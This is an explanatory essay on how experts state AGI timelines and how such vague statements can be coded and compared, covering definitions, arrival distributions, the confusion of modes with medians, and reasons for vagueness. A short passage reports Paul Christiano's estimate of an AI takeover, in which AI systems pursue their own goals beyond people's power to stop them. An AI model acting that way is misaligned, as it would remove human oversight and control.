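# Vague expert statements about when AGI will arrive, and how researchers code and compare them

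## What a complete forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches humans across most cognitive work, from writing software to diagnosing a patient. It is usually contrasted with a system that does one job, such as playing chess. Researchers, company heads and officials have argued for years over when AGI will arrive, because decisions about safety research, regulation and investment depend on whether it is three years away or thirty. They call a person's view of the arrival date a timeline, and someone with "short timelines" expects AGI soon.

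People's AGI timelines differ by decades, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they have different events in mind or describe similar beliefs with different kinds of numbers. To separate these causes, a reader needs every forecast to state the event, a date, the probability of the event by that date, and the day the forecaster spoke.

### The event

AGI has no single agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of related concepts and lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but doesn't specify what counts as most. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets a higher bar, defining AGI as an AI at least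 as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew on the psychology of human intelligence, which they divided into ten domains, such as memory and reasoning. They scored AI models on each domain, and in 2025 they put GPT-4 at 27 percent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Other writers focus on AI's effects, using the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

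Sarma and colleagues point out that AI abilities may stay jagged, exceptional in some domains and poor in others. A system could then satisfy OpenAI's wording well before it outdid the best experts at nearly everything. If AI instead improved evenly, it might reach these thresholds at about the same time, and the dispute would be mostly about wording. People also use the term AGI for different purposes. A labour economist cares about jobs, while someone who worries about losing control of AI cares more about whether it can pursue goals unsupervised or automate AI research. Neither is mistaken or has much reason to adopt the other's definition.

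Even a technical term may not make clear which event a forecaster means. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a common target in expert surveys, sometimes means AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and sometimes means AI that outperforms people at every task, which is harder to achieve.

A forecast can also be unclear about what counts as AGI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when many people use it; and when it begins to change productivity or labour markets on a large scale. The gaps between them can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major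 effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Wording alone can also shift the answer by decades. In one 2023 survey, the median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### The date, the probability and the day

Suppose the event is clear and a forecaster says "by 2040". That is little use without a probability, as an old forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo's illustrates. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project's scenario work, and in January 2026 he and his colleague Eli Lifland went back over their own past forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In 2018 he had put 30 percent on machines reaching parity with human intelligence by 2040. Lifland's guess is that this "maybe" corresponds to a 50 percent chance by 2070. The same belief thus yields 2040 or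 2070, depending on which probability goes with the date. (The figure of 2070 is soft, since getting from one stated point to another takes assumptions about the shape of the curve.)

Lifland's own position in 2021 was much more informative. It roughly matched a published forecast that gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He therefore thought it could well come late, with about a one-third chance that it would arrive after 2100 or never.

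The day a forecast was made matters most obviously when the forecast gives AGI's arrival as a number of years away. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when his probability of AGI reached 50 percent. He meant early 2027, but someone who reads the sentence quoted without its date in 2026 will think he meant 2029, two years too late.

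Forecasts that name a calendar year also become outdated, because people change their minds. In early 2020, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050. His date for the same probability was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, and December 2030 in January 2026. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved his date and Lifland's about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. An undated quotation from Kokotajlo could support almost any of these years.

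### The arrival distribution

A complete forecast gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each date. These probabilities form a curve called the arrival distribution, and a single date with its probability is one point on that curve. The curve never falls, and it levels off below 100 percent if the forecaster thinks AGI might never come. Here is the distribution of an invented forecaster who speaks on 1 January 2027.

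| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Average chance per year | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| 2030 | 7% | 7% | 41% |
| 2031 | 5% | 5% | 46% |
| 2032 | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| 2033–2037 | 15% | 3% | 65% |
| 2038–2047 | 15% | 1.5% | 80% |
| 2048–2067 | 10% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 2068–2107 | 5% | 0.125% | 95% |
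| Never | 5% | | |

The median is the date at which the last column reaches 50 percent, which is the end of 2032. Other percentiles are read the same way. The column reaches 10 percent at the end of 2027 (the 10th percentile) and 90 percent at the end of 2067 (the 90th), 40 years later. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028.

The most likely year comes long before the median because distributions of this kind tend to bunch up near the start and trail off to the right. AGI cannot arrive before the day of the forecast, but it can arrive very late. Our forecaster considers 2028 the most likely single year, yet gives only about a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028.

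To calculate the mean, or expected value, we multiply each date by its probability and add up the results. We can't do that here because the last row, "never", has no date. We could substitute one, but there is no natural choice, and the choice greatly affects the mean. If "never" counts as a thousand years from now, the 5 percent in that row adds 50 years to the mean; if it counts as a million years, it adds 50,000. If "never" counts as infinitely far off, the mean is infinite, and if it has no date, the mean is undefined. This is true for any probability of "never" above zero, even one in a billion.

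What one can calculate is the conditional mean, the average over only those cases in which AGI does arrive:

conditional mean = (sum of each probability × its time from now) ÷ (1 − probability of never)

If we date each period at its midpoint, the sum for our forecaster is about 11.0 years. Dividing by 0.95 gives a conditional mean of 11.6 years, or August 2038. This mean depends heavily on guesses about the remote future. If the forecaster moved the 5 percent for 2068–2107 to the two centuries after 2107, the mean would rise by more than six years, to late 2044, while the mode, the median and both percentiles would stay the same. However, a forecaster who puts more than 50 percent on "never" has no median date, though an early percentile may still exist.

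### What "two years" can mean

In casual talk, people reduce all this to a phrase such as "I have a two-year AGI timeline". In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (April 2026), Koby Lewis asked which measure they have in mind. Lewis first thought of the mean, which fails for the reason above. The remaining candidates were the conditional mean, the median and other percentiles. Lewis guessed that most people intend the median, because forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, which define their measure, tend to use it. This is reasonable but not strong evidence about speakers who don't define theirs, and Lewis allowed that some of them have no particular measure in mind. One reader replied that he usually thinks in modes, which he said makes timelines sound shorter.

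The invented forecaster could honestly say she has a two-year timeline if she means the mode, six years if she means the median, or nearly twelve if she means the conditional mean. Another speaker who says "two years" and means the median puts 50 percent on AGI by the end of 2028, while she puts 24 percent on it. Lewis recommends that speakers occasionally name the measure they are using and mention any serious probability that AGI never comes.

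### A most likely year mistaken for a median

A complete forecast states whether its year is the median, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, or the mode, the single most likely year. Readers can mistake one for the other. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, during 2027, advances to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Many people took the title as the year by which its authors thought AGI would probably arrive. On *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that 2027 had been close to lead author Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, though he cautioned that the answer depends somewhat on the milestone. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Co-author Scott Alexander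 acknowledged this in *Introducing AI 2027* and explained that the team kept 2027 because it was "still his modal prediction (and because it would be annoying to change)".

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that its timeline had slipped. *The Guardian* reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The project objected that the *Guardian* and others had compared its old mode with a different kind of figure from the new model. A fairer comparison uses the project's own list of dates, which gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. If we read "2028" as the middle of that year, as the project does, his timeline had lengthened by about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 in the title of *AI 2027*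 gives about three and a half years, but the extra year comes from comparing a mode with a median.

The same material could mislead readers in two other ways. The model's website showed results with Lifland's settings by default, and journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, although the two men's own medians were four years apart (Lifland's was January 2035). The website also displayed the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which the AI Futures Project notes can differ significantly from the median of many runs with varying inputs. For example, if AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030, using the median date for each gives 2030, but the chance that both have happened by then is only 25 percent.

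The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame, since it had not reported its old medians or its new modes very prominently. Its correction then confused a commenter on the post, who listed the most likely years for AGI (2029 for Kokotajlo, 2028 for Lifland) and the medians for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes human programmers (2030 and 2033). He asked how the coder could come after AGI, which would have to include it. The project answered, "The first is a mode. The second is a median." Comparing medians with medians resolves the confusion, at least for Lifland, whose median for AGI is January 2035, after his 2033 median for the coder. Kokotajlo's two medians are close, with the coder in 2030 and AGI in December of that year.

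In social science, coding means using a written rule to turn a statement into a date, range, probability or category. Vague statements need coding because they leave out at least one of the four parts of a complete forecast. Nobody can tell whether two speakers disagree until someone fills in what is missing, using a rule that others can check.

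## What experts say in public, and what they leave out

Well-known researchers and company heads talk about AGI mostly in interviews, lectures and essays, and they seldom give all four parts of a complete forecast. Many give a date or a range but no probability. Some give no date, or give one for an event they never define. The president of OpenAI has said since September 2026 that AGI is already here. How much of a forecast a listener can work out depends on which part is missing.

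### No date at all

In December 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, defines the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand it, and notes that it has no agreed threshold. "On the eve" suggests days or months, but Altman gave no number, and his earlier remarks don't clarify the timing. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. In July 2026 ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), yet in December he spoke of the singularity as still ahead. He may have changed his mind, or he may use the word loosely.

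Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also gave no date when he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. This shows that his view changed, but not what it is now. His 2023 statement that general-purpose AI "may be 20 years away or less", down from his earlier estimate of 20 to 50 years, helps a little. But "closer" than that could still mean fifteen years or two, and superintelligence is harder to reach than general-purpose AI.

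Sceptics leave out dates too. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, publicly criticised short timelines in 2023 without offering a date of his own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also gave no date when she argued in 2021 that belief in short timelines rests on four fallacies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes checkable predictions, but about narrower questions. In 2025 he predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of test tasks by the end of that year. He was right, but readers can infer very little from the prediction about when he expects AGI.

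A statement with no date can never turn out to be wrong. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the AI industry's promises are nearly impossible to verify because they lie in an undefined future. The same criticism applies equally to a sceptic who calls AGI "distant".

### A date or a range, but no probability

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, usually gives a range. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala adds in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. We therefore know roughly what he is predicting and the day he spoke, but not how much probability he puts on the range. If he puts 80 percent on it and splits the rest evenly between earlier and later dates, he gives AGI only a 10 percent chance of arriving after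 October 2029, which would be remarkably confident. If he means only that his median falls between October 2028 and October 2029, he could still see a one-in-four chance that AGI takes until the late 2030s.

Hassabis also changed the form of his statement during the year. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, lists three versions. In April he called AGI very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year at most, and in October two to three. In calendar dates, these are by April 2031, mid-2029 to mid-2031, and October 2028 to October 2029. Hassabis said that he keeps moving his expected date closer, but it is harder to tell by how much. His estimate may not have moved at all between April and June, since "within five years" could have been the far end of the range he gave in June.

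Some speakers give only an earliest or a latest date. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects predictions about AI every year, and her 2025 list includes one from Bindu Reddy, who runs the company Abacus.AI: "true AGI that will automate work is at least 18 months away". Someone who expects AGI in 2028 or in 2128 could have said this. Elon Musk gave a latest date. He said in 2025 that superintelligence, by which he meant AI "smarter than any human at anything", "may happen this year" and would otherwise come "next year for sure". Taken literally, his statement puts a 100 percent probability on superintelligence arriving by the end of 2026, but he did not say how likely each year was.

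A listener learns even less from "could" and "may". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that, at the recent rate of progress, "we could reach" AI with expert-level knowledge in every domain by 2028. This means only that such AI is possible by then. In the same year Ege Erdil, who has worked on forecasting AI, called the full automation of remote work within ten years "plausible" and then gave it a probability of around 30 percent. So he thought it would probably not happen in that time, which nobody could have learned from "plausible" alone.

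Other speakers give a time frame and use stronger wording. Altman said in 2025 that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that we are "quite likely" to get AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in the next two to three years. If Altman used "probably" in its ordinary sense of more likely than not, his median date for AGI is before January 2029, but the probability he had in mind could have been 55 percent or 95 percent.

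### A risk mistaken for an arrival date

The Hinton Lectures also produced a warning about the risk of disaster that sounds like a short AGI timeline but gives no date for AGI. The main speaker was Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He told the audience there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within the next three years. Field described him as bringing forward the timeline for a threat that many assume is decades away.

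*Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes Christiano's lecture at greater length, and this version is much less vague. By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because he hoped governments would slow development down. The shorter report of the same lecture gave only the word "high" and a time window, leaving out the definition, the estimate and the condition attached to it.

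A takeover requires AI capable of one, so if Christiano puts about 50 percent on a takeover by November 2029, he must put at least 50 percent on such AI existing by then, on the same condition. His probability for such AI could be far higher, since it might never attempt a takeover, or might fail. Such AI also need not be AGI, because it might be superb at hacking and strategy and still do some ordinary jobs badly.

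About a week later Christiano came closer to giving a forecast. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He added that if the industry does not slow down, the chance that superintelligence arrives in that year is perhaps one in three. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said that he spoke as a private citizen. His superintelligence estimate gives one point on an arrival distribution, about 33 percent by November 2027 if there is no slowdown. If superintelligence includes everything AGI can do, his probability for AGI by that date, on the same condition, can't be lower.

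### A date for an undefined event

In late August 2026, Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し AstraはすでにAI研究インターン級の能力* (2026) reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year. The date is precise, and "internal" makes clear that he did not mean a public release. But whether a system can be called AGI depends on who is judging. A week later, *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, added that OpenAI executives considered themselves 80 percent of the way there. That figure measures progress, not probability, and the last fifth of a project can take longer than the rest.

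Even a detailed description can leave the event unclear. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, use any interface available to someone doing digital work, reason through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, and interface with the physical world. One reader of Taylor's list argued that this forecast is much more modest than it looks. He said the Nobel-level discoveries it seems to predict take years of work, while Anthropic described only tasks of up to a few weeks.

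### "Already here"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI.

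Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of a briefing in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He described AGI instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

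If Brockman is right, AGI had arrived by 3 September 2026, and every forecast of a later date is wrong. The following month, Hassabis said it was still two to three years away. They may disagree about what Astra can do, but more likely they define AGI differently, since Hassabis requires human-level cognition in all areas and Brockman uses a vaguer standard. The same difficulty arises within OpenAI. In statements made about a week apart, its chief executive said AGI was a few months away and Brockman, its president, said it was already here.

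### How common vagueness is

In 2024, Zershaaneh Qureshi of the research group Convergence Analysis reviewed predictions of transformative AI and similar milestones. Her summary table has entries for 13 people.

| What the entry gives | Who | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At least one probability | Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei | 4 |
| A number of years described as plausible | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman | 4 |
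| Expected arrival by a date, without a probability | Ray Kurzweil, Jensen Huang | 2 |
| A lower bound only ("over a century away") | Robin Hanson | 1 |
| "Distant (unspecified)" | Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell | 2 |

Nine of the 13 gave no probability. Of the four who did, only Karnofsky and Cotra gave probabilities for several dates. Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, was 90 percent confident in 2023 that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, but that doesn't show how he split the remaining 10 percent between "sooner" and "later or never". Amodei's entry is firmer than his actual statement, which was that human-level AI could arrive in two or three years and that "it could be 50-50", so he hedged the probability as well as the date.

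The table probably makes experts look more precise than they are, because the 13 people in it are not a random sample. Qureshi began with a list of people well known in the field and searched for a recent prediction by each. Many had made none, and most of those people aren't in the table. Those who had made one leaned towards short timelines, so she looked for sceptics. She chose Hanson, an economist, partly because he had put rough numbers on his view, which she noted many sceptics don't do.

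Qureshi also warned against comparing the entries directly. They concern different kinds of AI, and some leave it unclear whether the date is for building a system or for using it widely. The forecasters chose different years and different probabilities, and some only called a date plausible or implausible. She kept the vague entries anyway, to show the full range of views.

A newer, rougher count comes from Taylor's list of 58 predictions made in 2025 for the years 2026 to 2032. About ten of them include a percentage, betting odds or a median. Many of the predictions concern something narrower than AGI, such as the size of data centres. Taylor calls the list a convenience sample and says she prefers specific predictions, so one in six is lower than might be expected.

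Some of this vagueness comes from how experts are quoted. One forecaster on the list predicted that a particular line of research would, within six months, produce a small model about as good as GPT-4. Taylor's excerpt gave no probability, but the forecaster replied to her with a passage from his original post, which had given about 75 percent. As with Christiano's lecture, the short version left out a number the expert had given. A coder who works from lists or headlines will therefore judge experts to be vaguer than they were.

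### Complete forecasts

Some people do give a definition, a probability and a date. In 2025, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave a 75 percent probability of AGI by the end of 2028. He defined AGI as AI that can replace the human, at lower cost, in "the power-weighted majority of human jobs". The weighting presumably makes a minister's job count for more than a clerk's. His prediction is clear even to readers who dispute his definition or his number. He also gave probabilities for other years, so readers can plot part of his probability curve without guessing.

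In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, put the probability of transformative AI at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Two years earlier, she had built a forecasting model with a median of 2052, close to her own view at the time. We can calculate from these figures that her median moved about twelve years earlier, but we can't do the same for Altman's remarks about the singularity.

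In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a nearly complete forecast when he spoke of "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". It includes a probability and a date, but readers have to look up what he means by AGI. The forecast is still more informative than the ranges given by his co-founder Hassabis, though we can't tell whether the two men disagree.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project publish medians for several named milestones and revise them in public. Readers can still mistake other figures for these medians. The figures that Taylor quotes for Lifland come from a run of the project's model with every input set to his median. The run reaches superintelligence in July 2034, half a year before his own median for AGI, a less advanced milestone, in January 2035. Lifland labelled the run correctly and never meant its result to be his median date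 for superintelligence.

### Forecasts and targets that have fallen due

Companies sometimes announce dated targets, but a company may set a target that it expects to miss. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first target seems to have been met, since Ledge.ai reported in late August 2026 that Astra already had the abilities of a research intern. However, interns vary a good deal, so people could still dispute whether an AI has matched one.

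OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and, with more hedging, more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This forecast was too cautious. Constantin reports that by November 2026 Christiano could cite hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Altman's 2025 essay had also correctly said that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights.

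Forecasts for 2025 were less accurate. Taylor judged that most of those she checked had overestimated AI's progress, though she noted that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. Musk had said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" the next year. Taylor called this mostly false but hard to judge, because AI was far better at some things than at others. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. Because he had defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, Taylor could simply mark his prediction false.

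Taylor had more trouble with Amodei's 2025 prediction that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". The statement has a deadline and a number, but the number is a share of code, not a probability. Taylor marked it false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count raw lines, because a trivial script can generate any number of them. A reader replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of code and probably what Amodei had in mind. After looking at the transcript, he thought Amodei might have meant economically useful code. They also discussed whether to look at Anthropic alone or at software companies in general. In the end, the reader thought that Amodei was probably wrong, but that the true share might well be high.

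## Why experts avoid dates and probabilities

Amodei gave a deadline and a number for AI-written code, so readers could later debate how wrong he was, which they can't do with Altman's remark about the eve of the singularity. Fear of being wrong is an obvious explanation for vagueness, but there are several others, and the reason affects how we should read a vague statement. An expert who gives no date because she has no idea when AGI will arrive has a very wide probability distribution over arrival dates, while one who gives no date because her company's lawyers asked her not to could have a distribution of any shape.

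### Real uncertainty

Some experts give no date because they don't know one. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Forecasters also get little practice at predicting AGI because it will arrive once at most, whereas weather forecasters can check their predictions every day.

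In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that one reason he usually refuses to predict when superintelligence will arrive is that it requires conceptual breakthroughs, whose timing nobody can predict. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, also thought the field needed breakthroughs, and in the 1970s he guessed that they would take between five and 500 years.

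However, uncertainty doesn't explain why experts give no distribution, because a very uncertain forecaster can still give a wide one, such as a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2150. McCarthy's guess is at least a range, and Bengio attached 90 percent confidence to his.

Some experts also give probabilities for things that are harder to estimate than AGI's arrival. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. That estimate depends on whether very powerful AI will be built, what it would do and how well people would respond. Someone who can make it can presumably also estimate the probability of AGI by 2030.

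### An undefined target

Another of Russell's reasons is that there is no clear threshold. Machines surpass people in one area after another, so superintelligence may not arrive on any particular day. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that most papers about AGI don't define "general".

The lack of an agreed definition makes a bare date hard to interpret, but an expert can easily get around this by choosing a definition, as Critch did, or by giving one date for each of two definitions. Companies have also settled on a definition when money was at stake. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. This is a strange measure of intelligence, since a very popular chatbot might meet it, but an accountant could check whether the threshold had been reached.

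### Scientific habit

Researchers learn not to claim more than their evidence supports, and no experiment yields a date for AGI. Two of the field's founders also made forecasts that proved wrong. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Russell cites both forecasts as a reason for not adding his own.

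The scientific habit of not going beyond the evidence explains why some experts stay silent better than it explains why others are vague. Careful scientists report uncertain measurements with error bars. Meteorologists give the chance of rain as a percentage, and climate scientists tie the word "likely" to a stated range of probabilities. Hinton's statement that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed already goes beyond anything an experiment could show, and leaving out a number makes it harder to check without making it more rigorous.

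Many researchers give numbers when asked directly. Thousands did so in the 2023 survey on high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour, which defined its targets, asked for dates and probabilities, and kept the answers anonymous. We can't tell which of these features of the survey mattered most, but evidently many experts have a number, or can produce one, that they don't mention in lectures.

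### The cost of being wrong in public

Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within a particular two-year window. If she predicts that window, she expects an 80 percent chance of looking wrong. If a vague remark would leave her reputation unchanged, naming the window is worthwhile only if being right would help her reputation more than four times as much as being wrong would hurt it. A vague remark may even help her reputation, because she can say she predicted AGI was close if it comes soon and point out that she never gave a date if it doesn't.

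A probability ought to protect an expert, since a single outcome can't refute "20 percent", but in practice people remember the year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, complained that the title *AI 2027* would damage its authors' credibility once 2027 came, for a short-term gain. They replied that 2027 was roughly their most likely year and that their website had made this clear. One member of the team has since said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

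Other people defended the title. One thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another argued that people with very short timelines should state them loudly, to convey the urgency and to let everyone see if they turn out to be wrong. So naming a date has benefits too, and the drawbacks vary from person to person. Musk, for example, made a similar forecast for 2026 after his forecast for 2025 turned out mostly false.

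Many experts who think AGI is far away give no date, which suggests that embarrassment is not the main worry. If it were, we would also expect experts to favour distant dates, because these are less likely to be proved wrong during their careers. A forecast of AGI by 2028 can fail in two years, while a forecast of 2070 will probably not be tested until after the speaker's career ends, unless AGI arrives early.

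### Distortion by the press

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recounts being asked when superintelligent AI would arrive, during a World Economic Forum session in January 2015 whose rules forbade naming the speakers. He stressed that he was speaking off the record and said that it would probably be within his children's lifetime. Within about two hours, the *Daily Telegraph* had published an article that named him and showed pictures of Terminator robots, under the headline "'Sociopathic' robots could overrun the human race within a generation".

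Russell used "within my children's lifetime" to mean something like eighty years, which he considered more cautious than the typical view among AI researchers. The headline changed this to a generation, usually 25 or 30 years, and described the arrival of superintelligence as a conquest by robots. An expert may well say less after being misreported like this. But Russell's remark was already vague, because it gives only a latest date and readers have to guess how long he expects his children to live. "More likely than not within eighty years" would have been harder to misreport as "within a generation".

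Journalists still make forecasts sound firmer than they are. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicted that AI will surpass people at practically every task within a few years at most if its exponential progress continues, which he said is not certain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted this prediction with its condition, but first told readers that Amodei had a "strong belief" that we would face a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. A hurried reader would remember the shorter timeline and miss the condition.

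Reporters can also make an expert seem vaguer than he was, as happened with Christiano's coin flip. But Altman was writing on his own blog when he said the takeoff had started, and he still gave no date for superintelligence.

### Commercial interest

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AI companies benefit from presenting AGI as both near and distant. Calling it imminent gives investors a reason to hurry and governments a reason not to interfere. Because the companies also call it uncertain and perhaps decades off, nobody can hold them to account when it fails to appear. They also benefit from being vague about what AGI is for. A promise to cure diseases, speed up the economy and discover new energy sources appeals to more kinds of investor than a promise to do one thing, and is easier to revise after a disappointment.

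One of his examples is Altman's statement in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is mid-2038. Counting in days makes even the later date sound close. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in April the company raised up to $40 billion.

Belsunces Gonçalves says that changes in companies' timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, but he doesn't test this. A test would compare many dated statements with the dates of funding rounds. A single match proves little, because a company that raises money often will make most of its statements shortly before or after a round. One of his own examples also doesn't fit the claim. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025 he gave it a 50 percent chance within three years, which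 is also 2028. Legg's median was the same even though Google had bought his company and investment in AI had grown enormously in between.

If saying that AGI is near attracts investment, and saying that it is far off avoids accountability, then the theory that commercial incentives shape these statements fits whatever a company says. The theory also does little to explain why sceptics with nothing to sell are vague. And beliefs about AGI may influence investment as well as be influenced by it. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as evidence about the future, because investors lose their own money if they are wrong.

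### What a biased speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests. Its analysis also applies to AI, for example to a company head who knows more about AGI than his audience and wants them to think it is nearer than it is.

Let "how soon" be a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means AGI is very distant and 1 means it is imminent. The speaker knows the number, but the listener considers all values equally likely. The listener wants her estimate to be as close to the truth as possible, while the speaker wants it to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, his bias. She knows his bias but can't check what he says, and he faces no penalty for lying.

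Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the listener believed exact numbers, a speaker who knew the value was 0.5 would say 0.6. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1 from whatever he said, so he would say 0.7 instead, and she would have to subtract more. Their adjustments would never settle, so she can't rely on exact numbers.

She can rely on something coarser. Say he calls AGI "distant" when the value is below 0.3 and "soon" when it is above. When she hears "distant", her best estimate is the middle of that range, 0.15. When she hears "soon", it is 0.65. If the true value is 0.2, he would like her to believe 0.3. "Distant" leaves her 0.15 below that and "soon" takes her 0.35 above it, so he prefers to tell the truth. If the true value is exactly 0.3, he would like her to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. This is what fixes the split. For a split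 at x and a bias of b, his preferred estimate must lie halfway between her two estimates:

x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the split is at 0.3. With a bias of 0.25, it falls to 0, so the expert would say "soon" whatever he knew, and the listener would learn nothing. N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias. Three messages require a bias below about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two, while a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven.

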